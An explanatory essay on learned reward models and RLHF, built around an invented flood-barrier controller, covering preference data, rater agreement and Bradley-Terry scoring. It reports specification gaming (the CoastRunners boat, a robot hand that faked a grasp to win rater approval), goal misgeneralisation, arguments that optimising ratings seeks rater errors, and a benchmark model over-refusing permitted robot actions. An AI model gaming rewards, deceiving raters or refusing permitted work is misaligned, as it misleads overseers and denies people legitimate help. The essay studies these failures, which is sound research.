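# Learned rewards for protecting humanity, and whether they can be made robust

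## What a learned reward is and why people want one

A learned reward is a score from a machine-learning model trained on human judgements, and it is used to shape an AI system's behaviour during training. Researchers use learned rewards when they want a system to pursue something they can recognise but cannot write as a formula. "Protect humanity" is an extreme example. Smaller goals, such as "answer helpfully" or "do a backflip", raise the same difficulty, and most of the evidence about learned rewards comes from them.

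The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. The system observes its situation and acts, and after each step it receives a number, the *reward*. The rule that turns situations into actions is the *policy*. In practice a policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability; it may steer a robot or write a chatbot's answers. Training adjusts the policy so that its rewards add up to as much as possible. If a policy π meets situations s₁, s₂, … and takes actions a₁, a₂, …, training looks for the π with the highest value of

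J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ) ],

where r is the reward function and E is the average over everything that might happen. Whatever r leaves out, training ignores. If two courses of action earn the same total, nothing in the procedure favours the one that people would have preferred.

### How a hand-written reward goes wrong

Traditionally a programmer writes r by hand, or borrows a score that somebody else wrote. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI borrowed one from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The trained boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets again and again,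 timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The game score was a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for what people value. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect good racing, and it probably does when people are trying to win the race. But training searched a much wider range of behaviour and found some for which the score did not reflect racing at all. Clark and Amodei thought the problem was general, because designers often cannot capture exactly what they want and so use "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

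Rewards for more serious tasks have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on training self-driving cars and closely examines the rewards in ten of them. Nine of the ten could be used to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher total. The paper also calculates how many kilometres a car must average between collisions for driving to score better than staying parked. For all nine rewards, that distance was no longer than a rough estimate of the average for a legally drunk American teenager, although one of the rewards came from a racing game, where safe driving wasn't necessary.

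Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The weight on a crash was therefore whatever happened to work with one learning algorithm and one length of training, not an estimate of how bad a crash is. Nobody knows how a stronger learner would behave with the same weight.

### Learning the reward from judgements

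The alternative leaves r open and lets a model fill it in from examples:

1. People judge cases. Usually they look at two pieces of behaviour, or two outcomes, and choose the better one.
2. A separate model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those choices. It gives each case a number, and its training raises the number of the chosen case relative to the other (by the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability of a choice).
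3. The predicted number becomes the reward, and the policy trains on it.
4. People judge samples of the policy's new behaviour, the reward model learns from the fresh judgements, and the cycle repeats.

Training uses predicted human judgments because a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, and people can't grade all of it. People judge the policy again at the end because the changed policy does things that nobody had seen when the judging began.

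Earlier researchers had tried versions of this on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled it up to deep neural networks. Human judges compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train policies that performed nearly as well as those trained on the tasks' hand-written rewards. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, the judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the policy did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's score. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. *Learning through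 human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that a person had to review only about 0.1 per cent of the behaviour. Five thousand judgements took roughly five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

Those tasks already had rewards, which the team hid so that it would have something to compare with. The backflip had no existing reward, and a simulated one-legged robot learned it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, a short formula that rewarded backward rotation, and rewarded it more at greater height. The robot trained on that formula also flipped, but less elegantly. This comparison proves little, because it covers a single behaviour and the people who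 judged the elegance had built the method, but it shows why a learned reward is attractive.

Researchers still cite a failure from the same project. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The judges approved, and the reward model correctly predicted their approval. More comparisons through the same camera would presumably have made the problem worse. OpenAI solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth.

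Training on Pong went wrong for a different reason. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless identical rallies. The comparisons in this test came from the game's true score, so they contained no human error. But the reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and had to extrapolate to everything later. Collecting new comparisons during training helped, whereas giving the judges a better view would not have.

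This procedure has since become standard for language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the user's prompt as the situation and the model's answer as the action. They explain that people are asked to compare answers because it is often much easier to choose between two than to write an ideal one. They also cover newer methods that skip the separate reward model. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that the mathematics comes from control engineering, where a reward usually has a clear best solution, such as the least energy a machine can use. Human preferences have no such clear best solution, and they drift over time. Lambert and colleagues therefore regard a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values, so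 a learned reward is still a proxy for those values.

### Why judging cases might succeed where rules fail

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell set out the general argument for the approach in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They start from the premise that human values, meaning people's full and detailed preferences, are too complex for simple rules, partly because values are hard to separate from facts. A rule that mentions gender works only if the system can recognise gender, and Irving and Askell cite commercial classifiers that misclassified 1 per cent of white men and up to 34 per cent of black women. People also have sound intuitions whose underlying rule they cannot state, but they may still be able to judge whether a particular case is better or worse. A model trained on enough of these judgements could then have the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules" as the people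 who gave them, without anyone having to write the rules down.

For this to work, people's judgements of cases have to be mostly right, and the model has to extend them to new cases roughly as people would. Irving and Askell leave the question about the model to others, but acknowledge several problems with people's judgements. Quick answers reflect bias. Some questions need expertise that the judge lacks, such as whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, and others, such as designing the best transit system, are too big for anyone to think through. Sometimes the right answer depends on a community's customs. Irving and Askell would like to capture the answer people would give with their biases corrected, all relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They add that real people may not have a well-defined reflective equilibrium.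 So the argument gives a good reason to collect judgements instead of writing rules, but a much weaker reason to treat any given judgement as correct.

Irving and Askell also see a way to limit the damage. If a system detects that the answer to a question depends on something people disagree about, it can hold off acting and let them deliberate. They believe that inaction is usually a safe fallback, though how reassuring that is depends on the task.

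### An invented example: the flood barriers

A hypothetical but realistic example is a river city that puts an AI system in charge of its flood barriers and rewards it for protecting residents. Every hour, the system reads the river gauges and the weather forecast and decides which gates to open or close. The rule it uses to make these decisions is called its policy. Closing the main barrier keeps the centre dry, but it pushes water towards a low-lying eastern district and stops the ferry that takes patients to the hospital. Opening a side channel spares the district but floods farms upstream.

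Engineers can write rewards for similar problems. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test environments for reinforcement learning, includes a simulated dam. Its reward is the sum of terms for meeting the daily demand for water and avoiding overflow, and weighted penalties for releasing more than the demand or attempting a release that the dam cannot physically make. A formula suits that task because the operator's aims are quantities of water. For the barriers, someone would have to decide how to weigh flooded homes, delayed patients and lost harvests against one another. Rewarding a low reading on the gauge in the city centre would be simpler, but that reading doesn't show whether the eastern district is flooded.

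To build a learned reward, residents, engineers and doctors would compare pairs of simulated storms and choose the outcome that protected people better. A reward model trained on their choices would then score storms that nobody had compared. Leaving a gate open during a storm also has consequences, so doing nothing is not a safe default. Irving and Askell acknowledge the same problem for a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve one way or the other.

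### What people mean by "fuzzy"

Protection is a fuzzy goal, but that word covers several difficulties that call for different treatment.

Harm comes in degrees. Ankle-deep water in a cellar is bad, and two metres of water in a bedroom is far worse, with no sharp line between them. Representing these degrees is the easy part for a learned reward, because a reward is a number and can vary gradually.

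Ignorance is a different reason for hesitation. Judges may hesitate between two storms until they find out whether anyone was asleep in the flooded cellars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* has a similar example. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" to someone who only looks at him, while his height and weight may settle the question.

Other questions stay open even when all the facts are known. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, has he decapitated him? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an absolute borderline case, one that no method of inquiry could settle. Suppose the city keeps everyone in the eastern district safe by permanently moving them to other towns. Even if people knew every detail of the move, it would still be unclear whether it counts as "protecting the district's people". *Fuzziness* in the strict sense is this kind of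 ambiguity. More information would not remove it, so someone has to decide what the goal will mean.

A reward model's scores don't preserve these differences. Suppose half the judges prefer one storm and half the other. The harms may be about equal, the judges may lack a fact, or the question may have no settled answer. In each case the model learns nearly equal scores for the two storms. The 2017 experiment gave its judges separate buttons for "it's a tie" and "can't tell". The team counted a tie as half a vote for each clip but left the "can't tell" answers out of the data, so the reward contained no record of the cases that judges felt unable to compare.

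### What people mean by "robust"

The most modest claim of robustness is that a learned reward scores familiar cases correctly. Engineers can check this by withholding some of the judges' comparisons from training and counting how often the reward model predicts the judges' choices. For the barriers, this would show how well the model agrees with the judges about storms and gate settings like those they had already seen.

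The gate settings that a strong optimiser finds are harder to score accurately. Training moves towards whichever settings score highest, and some score highest only because the reward model overrates them. For instance, if the judges' maps stopped at the city boundary, a policy could raise its score by sending the water just beyond it. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a proxy loses its value once people optimise for it, as are CoastRunners and the endless Pong rallies.

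The remaining claim concerns the trained system. Even a faultless score can only reward what a policy does during training, and different aims can produce the same behaviour there. Suppose that in every training storm the people were safe exactly when the central gauge stayed low. A policy that had learned to keep the gauge low would earn the same reward as one that had learned to protect people, and the two would behave differently only when water came in from the east. *Reward Function Design*, an introduction to the subject for AI safety researchers, calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from specification gaming, in which the reward function itself rewards the wrong thing. Its clearest example is that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, although the brain's own reward system would rate the experience as good, because their learned values overrule that reward.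 Most of us would call this wise, but it is a warning for a programmer who hopes to set a system's aims by choosing its reward. Inspecting the reward model would not reveal that a policy follows the gauge, because the reward model has nothing wrong with it.

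## Asking people what protects and what harms

A reward model needs evidence of what people value, which researchers can get by watching people or by asking them. Watching takes less effort. The river city has records of how residents, engineers and ferry crews acted in past storms, and researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning to search for the reward function that best explains those actions. But people's actions depend on their competence as well as their values, and an observer sees only the combined effect.

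Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how serious this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the often faulty process that turns wants into actions. Together these produce the person's policy, p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to work out p and R. Take a resident who stays at home through every flood warning. Perhaps she values her home above her safety, or perhaps she values her safety and misjudges the river. Three stranger explanations always fit as well:

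- She wants nothing at all. R is zero everywhere, and her planner would produce the same actions whatever R was.
- She wants exactly what she does. R is 1 for each action she takes and 0 for every other, and her planner picks the highest reward.
- She hates everything she does. R is −1 for each action she takes and 0 for every other, and her planner picks the lowest reward.

More observation doesn't rule these out, because the proof already assumes an observer who knows π perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do to break such ties, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Each of the three odd explanations needs little more than π and a few lines of code, whereas a realistic one would have to specify every human bias and its strength. Reversing the sign of both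 the planner and the reward also leaves the actions unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Part of the argument is informal, because program length depends on the programming language and the claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture. Still, somebody has to add assumptions about how people err, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Asking people adds the assumption that a considered answer usually reflects what the person values. This seems safer than assuming that every action is rational, but it can fail too. Their paper cites research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

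### Choosing the question

People can judge an outcome (which storm ended worse?), an action (should the operator have opened the side channel?) or a rule (should hospital access come before farmland?). One advantage of basing a reward on outcomes, rather than actions or rules, is that it can still score the results if a policy finds gate settings that nobody thought to ask about.

However, people may agree less about outcomes, at least small ones. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, collected 78,000 Japanese examples, and three or four crowdworkers checked each label. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.74 on whether an action is acceptable and 0.78 on the duties of a role, such as invigilating an exam, but only 0.18 on which of two situations brings more well-being. One of those pairs contrasts dry air that dries a futon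 with dry air that makes someone thirsty, so the low stakes may explain some of the disagreement, and people would probably agree more about a flooded bedroom.

How people judge an action depends heavily on the setting. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up a chainsaw to cut a table leg, which is fine on a demolition job but alarming when the robot is clearing a dining table. A question about an action therefore has to describe the situation in some detail.

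Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, argues for having agents learn rules. In the paper's example, a robot carrying a parcel over a bridge meets people on the bridge and people drowning below it. A "moral judge" comments on individual decisions, and each comment teaches the robot a reason (someone is drowning, so attempt a rescue) or which of two reasons takes priority. The reasons apply wherever the same facts recur, and people can read them. A program played the judge in the experiments, so they don't show whether real people would comment consistently. Dargasz also discusses whether neglecting consequences and their probabilities is a weakness of the approach. That neglect would matter a great deal for flood control.

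People can also be asked either to rate outcomes one at a time or to compare them. A rating can show that an outcome is unacceptable, whereas a comparison may only show that it is less bad than the alternative. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) used ratings of 50 actions, classed those that scored below 50 as harmful, and measured how many harmful actions a system chose while it was still learning people's values. They also asked people how similar the actions were to one another. Systems with more human-like similarity judgements made fewer harmful choices, presumably because a penalty for one bad action also discouraged similar ones.

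Comparisons are better than ratings for fine distinctions. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) uses comparisons because a coarse numerical scale would make it hard to separate situations that are about equally good. Comparisons also avoid the problem that raters who agree about a situation may score it differently, one giving it 60 and another 80. The city could use comparisons for most of its data and a smaller number of ratings to mark what it considers intolerable.

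Experts know more than the public about what a gate setting will do, but they have no special authority over how much a farmer's harvest matters. Hired raters can come close to experts' standards, but do not always. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers choosing one of four texts agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed with hired raters only 38 per cent of the time on one task and 46 per cent on another, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Those raters worked from written instructions and about 100 examples. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which had raters choose between two summaries, hired raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent. The researchers' closer contact with raters in the second study may explain the difference, although the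 tasks also changed. Training residents until they agreed with the engineers about the barriers could hide disagreements that the city needs to know about.

Finally, raters may or may not be allowed to say that they cannot compare two outcomes. Forcing a choice records real hesitation as a preference and ranks outcomes that may have no ranking. But raters can use the option to avoid effort, and they will often skip the difficult pairs, where a policy most needs guidance. One compromise is to allow the answer but ask raters whether they think the outcomes are equal, lack a fact, or find that neither outcome seems better.

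### How far raters agree

Disagreement among raters limits how well any model can predict a rater's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the people who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 per cent of the time. A separate group that had produced none of the data agreed 77.3 ± 1.3 per cent of the time.

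*Learning to summarize from human feedback* found nearly the same rate, about 73 per cent, for choices between two summaries, and a short calculation shows what this implies. Suppose each rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this equal to 0.73 gives a q of about 0.84. Even a reward model that always picked the more popular answer would match a new rater only about 84 per cent of the time, and less often if the disagreement were concentrated on certain pairs.

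People may agree more easily about harm than about quality. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student raters agreed on 70 per cent of comparisons about helpfulness and 86 per cent of those about harmlessness, which would put the ceiling at about 82 per cent for helpfulness and 92 per cent for harmlessness. Taking the most common answer of three raters also helped in the summarisation study, raising agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. But raters who share a mistake also agree, so high agreement doesn't show that they are right.

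### Attempts to learn moral judgement

The ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Crowdworkers wrote most of them, other workers relabelled them, and the team threw out examples with low agreement. The best model they trained averaged 71 per cent on the ordinary test and 48 per cent on a deliberately harder one.

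Later models do much better on material of this kind. Takeshita and Rzepka found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 94 per cent on everyday morality and 93 per cent on comparisons of well-being. The second score can be this high despite a kappa of 0.18 because the dataset leaves out pairs on which the checkers split, so it tells us little about contested comparisons. The ETHICS team also collected about 1,000 contested cases and tested whether their models were less certain about them. The models scored between 56 and 69 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Irving and Askell suggest that a system should hold off when people disagree, which requires it to detect such cases. Newer models may be better at this.

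Delphi (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) learned from 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations that its developers took from existing datasets, including part of ETHICS. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that even a well-trained model of this kind could at best reproduce the results of polling the people behind the data. That might be good enough for a reward if the right people had answered, but the right people differ from place to place. The Japanese raters, for example, thought it unacceptable for one person to sing a children's cartoon theme at the end of a tearful graduation, while GPT-4o judged it acceptable.

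More recent work concentrates on physical danger, which is closer to protection. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark (Sermanet et al.) uses hospital injury reports and edited photographs to generate situations for a robot, and the model under test classifies instructions as undesirable or not. The dataset contains 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 83.6 per cent of the time without any written rules. The paper reports 84.3 per cent with the best set of machine-written rules, but that figure averages 87.7 per cent in normal use and 80.9 per cent when the prompt told the model to treat good as bad.

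A successor, ASIMOV-2.0, tests recognising a danger separately from judging what to do about it. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, had five people rate each item and dropped items on which the raters disagreed too much. The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury from a written description 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The top score was 74 per cent for judging whether a proposed action would reduce the risk, increase it or make no difference. A reward for protecting people needs this ability to judge actions, because it has to score what a policy does. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026.

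*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,632 tasks in which a model must choose a response, such as refusing, adding a precaution or calling a person, then identify the risk and propose a workable next step. Experts who relabelled a sample agreed well, with kappas of 0.84 for single images and 0.81 for sequences. Claude Opus 5.5 scored best, getting everything right in 56.1 per cent of the single-image tasks and 61.5 per cent of the sequences. It never went ahead with a harmful request, but in 49 per cent of the single-image tasks where the robot should have carried on, it chose something else. A flood controller with the same habit would keep closing barriers that should stay open, causing patients to miss the ferry.

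In Rosen, Singh and colleagues' *MoralityGym* (2026), designers rank the moral rules themselves instead of learning them from raters. It offers 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, a trolley will kill five people unless the system diverts it towards three others or pushes one person in front of it. The score combines the rules, with a weight of 200 on the first rule and 1 on the second. Working through the formula gives:

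| Choice | Deaths | Score if "do no personal harm" comes first | Score if "minimise deaths" comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The designer's ranking determines which choice wins. With "do no personal harm" first, the score also hardly distinguishes three deaths from five.

### Large numbers of victims

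People's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, a tendency that psychologists call scope insensitivity. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found something similar for human lives when they asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000, so each life counted for less when more people were in danger.

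A reward learned from raters' answers could favour actions that kill far more people on average. Suppose the answers led to a harm score that rose by one point for each tenfold increase in deaths, so that 10 deaths scored 1 and 10,000 deaths scored 4. A policy that minimised the expected score would accept a one-in-ten chance of 10,000 deaths (0.4 points) to avoid 10 certain deaths (1 point), although the gamble would kill 1,000 people on average.

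A well-being model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained has already made this kind of error, rating "Everyone on Earth died" as better than "I got into a severe car accident". It also rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, so the raters are unlikely to be the only cause. The raters had compared how pleasant situations were for the person in them, and such comparisons are poor training data for judging the end of humanity. Designers could instead ask people how bad one death or one flooded home is, then multiply by the number of deaths or homes. That would fix the arithmetic, but it assumes that harms add up, which some people would reject.

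### Harms that raters cannot see

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object won approval because the raters believed it had succeeded. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to correct for such mistakes by modelling what the rater believed. They describe each piece of behaviour by its features. The behaviour's true value is the sum of those features, each multiplied by how much the rater cares about it. The rater's score is the same sum over the features the rater *thinks* are present.

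In one of their examples, a rater scores computer code. Suppose the rater gives working code 3 points and would take off 10 for a security hole (invented numbers). If a program works but has a hole that the rater misses, it gets 3. An ordinary reward model, trained only on programs and their scores, learns that a working program with a hole is worth 3, the same as one without. With a record of the rater's beliefs, the system can infer that the score doesn't reflect the hole. But if the rater notices no hole in any of the programs, the scores are consistent with any value for a hole, even a positive one.

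A second working program also has a hole, but the rater notices this one and gives the program −7. The difference between the two scores shows that a hole lowers a score by 10 points, so the system can correct the first program's score to −7 as well, even though the rater still hasn't found its hole.

In general, the method works if the features that raters perceive, across all the cases they judge, cover every combination that can occur. A harm that no rater notices stays unmeasured however many judgements the city collects. The method also requires knowing what raters believe, and Lang and Forré admit that specifying this exactly is unrealistic. They suggest building an approximate belief model from the internal features of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

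### Whether systematic error is fatal

Adding more raters reduces random errors, but not the errors caused by scope insensitivity or hidden harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, considers errors of this kind lethal. He argues that the best predictor of human ratings also predicts the raters' mistakes, so a powerful system that maximised the predicted ratings would seek out situations that people wrongly rate highly.

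*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about this argument, begins with one participant doubting that a slightly wrong reward model would kill anyone, rather than just lose some value where it is wrong. The second participant replies that an approximation is good enough if it is roughly right everywhere, and that even larger errors are tolerable among some outcomes that rank very low under both the model and the true values. The danger comes from regions where ratings are wildly wrong, and the second participant thinks there are many. The everyday evidence is milder. For example, a visitor may spend 95 per cent of a day at a theme park in queues, yet the queues make up perhaps a third of the memory.

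The doubter's best counterargument is that, with a trillion varied examples of happy people, a capable model might learn a concept of happiness that was vague only in ways that don't matter. For instance, it might be unsure whether happy people need biological bodies, but never mistake an unconscious imitation for a happy person. The other participant accepts that a model could learn such a concept, and even that a system which truly pursued it might turn out all right. They disagree about whether training on ratings would produce that system. The other participant expects the training to produce one that pursues the ratings themselves.

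Neither side offers a measurement that would settle the disagreement, but both accept that errors in the learned reward matter most when they are large and affect outcomes that a policy can reach. For the flood barriers, engineers could simulate most of what the gates can do and check the ratings of the results, including storms with many victims and damage outside the city. Nobody can list the outcomes that a system protecting humanity in general could bring about, and many of them would be catastrophes that no rater has ever seen.

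## Fitting a score to the answers

Training needs a number for every outcome, but people who compare outcomes say only which they prefer. Most reward models turn these choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare things two at a time.

Suppose a storm is coming and the river city's judges consider three plans. Plan A closes the main barrier and opens the side channel. The centre stays dry, but some eastern homes get two hours' warning before flooding to 40 centimetres, the ferry stops and the upstream farms flood. Plan B gives the same warning but leaves the barrier open. The ferry runs and the farms stay dry, but people in the centre's basement flats could drown. Plan C leaves the barrier open and gives no warning.

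### From choices to scores

The model gives each plan a score r. It assumes that a judge perceives each score with some random error and picks the plan that seems better. The shape of the error determines the formula. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Bradley-Terry corresponds to errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic curve, which makes the probability that a judge prefers A to B

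P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. Turning the formula round gives the gap from the share of judges who chose A:

r_A − r_B = ln( P / (1 − P) ).

If 73 per cent prefer A to B, the gap between their scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. If B beats C by the same margin, the two gaps add up to about 1.99, and the model predicts that 88 per cent would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. If the errors followed a normal distribution instead, the prediction would be 89 per cent, so the exact shape of the distribution matters little for choices like these.

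A reward model also has to score plans that no judge has seen, so it computes r from a description of the storm, the gate settings and the results. Engineers often start with a pretrained language model and, as Liu and colleagues describe, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the whole network to minimise

L = sum over all comparisons of ln( 1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) ).

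Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice a person made. With 73 judges for A and 27 for B, the average loss is 0.69 at a score gap of zero, 0.58 at a gap of 0.99 and 0.67 at a gap of 2, so training settles at 0.99. This is logistic regression on score differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that the resulting reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

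### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores, so it doesn't change the predictions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that even unlimited comparisons would determine the scores only up to such a constant. A score of zero therefore has no meaning. If judges only compare plans for the same storm, the constant can differ from storm to storm, and the scores can't show which storm the city came through better.

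A gap measures how predictable a choice is, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody prefers the corrected version in both cases, so both corrections get the same large gap. They prove that no training method using only choices can always find the system people would prefer overall, because choices don't reveal how much of one improvement is worth giving up for another.

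Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five people valued each of more than 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than simply choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices. The first model had an advantage, since it was tested on the kind of number it was trained on, but the amounts do contain information that the choices lack. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that ordinary Bradley-Terry scores weakly reflect strength of preference, and that using the time people take to choose improves the estimate. Stated payments are still prone to scope insensitivity, as the bird survey showed.

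Unanimous choices constrain the scores even less. Suppose every judge prefers a storm with no deaths to one with a single death, and a storm with a single death to one with a thousand. A gap of 5 between the scores in each pair predicts each choice with 99.3 per cent confidence, a gap of 10 does better still, and the loss keeps falling however large the gaps become. L. R. Ford found the general condition in 1957, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) restates it. No finite scores fit best if the items can be split into two groups and one group won every comparison with the other.

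Something other than the data then has to stop the gaps from growing. Engineers often use regularisation, a penalty on large values. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026), which meets the same problem in scoring language models' reasoning, subtracts half the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. Applying this penalty to the three storms gives:

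| Judges per pair | No deaths | One death | A thousand deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 0 | −3.36 |

The size of the gaps between scores depends on how many judges the city hired. Although no judge made a mistake, the score falls as much between no deaths and one death as between one death and a thousand. A policy that maximised the average score would therefore accept almost a 50 per cent chance of a thousand deaths to avoid one certain death.

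The form of the reward model can also determine the gaps between scores. Suppose three storms kill no one, one person and 1,000 people. If the score falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the gap between the second and third storms is 999 times the gap between the first and second. If it falls with the logarithm of deaths plus one, the ratio is only about nine. Both versions rank the storms correctly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that methods without a separate reward model lose a source of regularisation. The policy may then end up always choosing the same action.

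Nearly unanimous choices cause a different problem, because small errors in fitting them can greatly change the model's other predictions. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) analyses this problem. Suppose judges compare two sensible plans only with a disastrous third. The first plan is preferred to the disaster by 99 per cent of judges, and the second by 98 per cent. One training run might estimate the first figure as 98.01 per cent and another as 99.99 per cent. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first run predicts that people would split evenly between the sensible plans, while the second predicts that 99.5 per cent would choose the first plan. The city would do better to have judges compare plans of similar quality directly.

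Sometimes no scores fit the choices exactly. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, the formula implies that A beats C 88 per cent of the time. Suppose the real figure is 60 per cent. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that exact scores exist only if the score gaps implied by each pair add up to zero around every loop. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.41 ≈ 1.58, so no exact scores exist here. Training still produces scores, but if each pair has equally many comparisons, they predict 61 per cent for both A over B and B over C, and 72 per cent for A over C, which is wrong for every pair.

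Consistent biases pass this test. If judges prefer plans in a familiar format, the fitted score counts the format as part of a plan's value, and a strong enough preference can reverse the ranking. Butler and Whelan describe an extension that estimates a separate advantage for whichever option appears first, but this approach only corrects biases that somebody has thought of. When judges hold conflicting values, fitting one score to their answers amounts to applying a voting rule.

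### Asking a judge model

A language model can replace the human judges if somebody writes down the principles it should apply. Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022), using 16 principles about harm. One was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. For each pair of answers, the researchers gave a judge model one principle at random and had it choose (A) or (B). They recorded the probability it gave to each letter and trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

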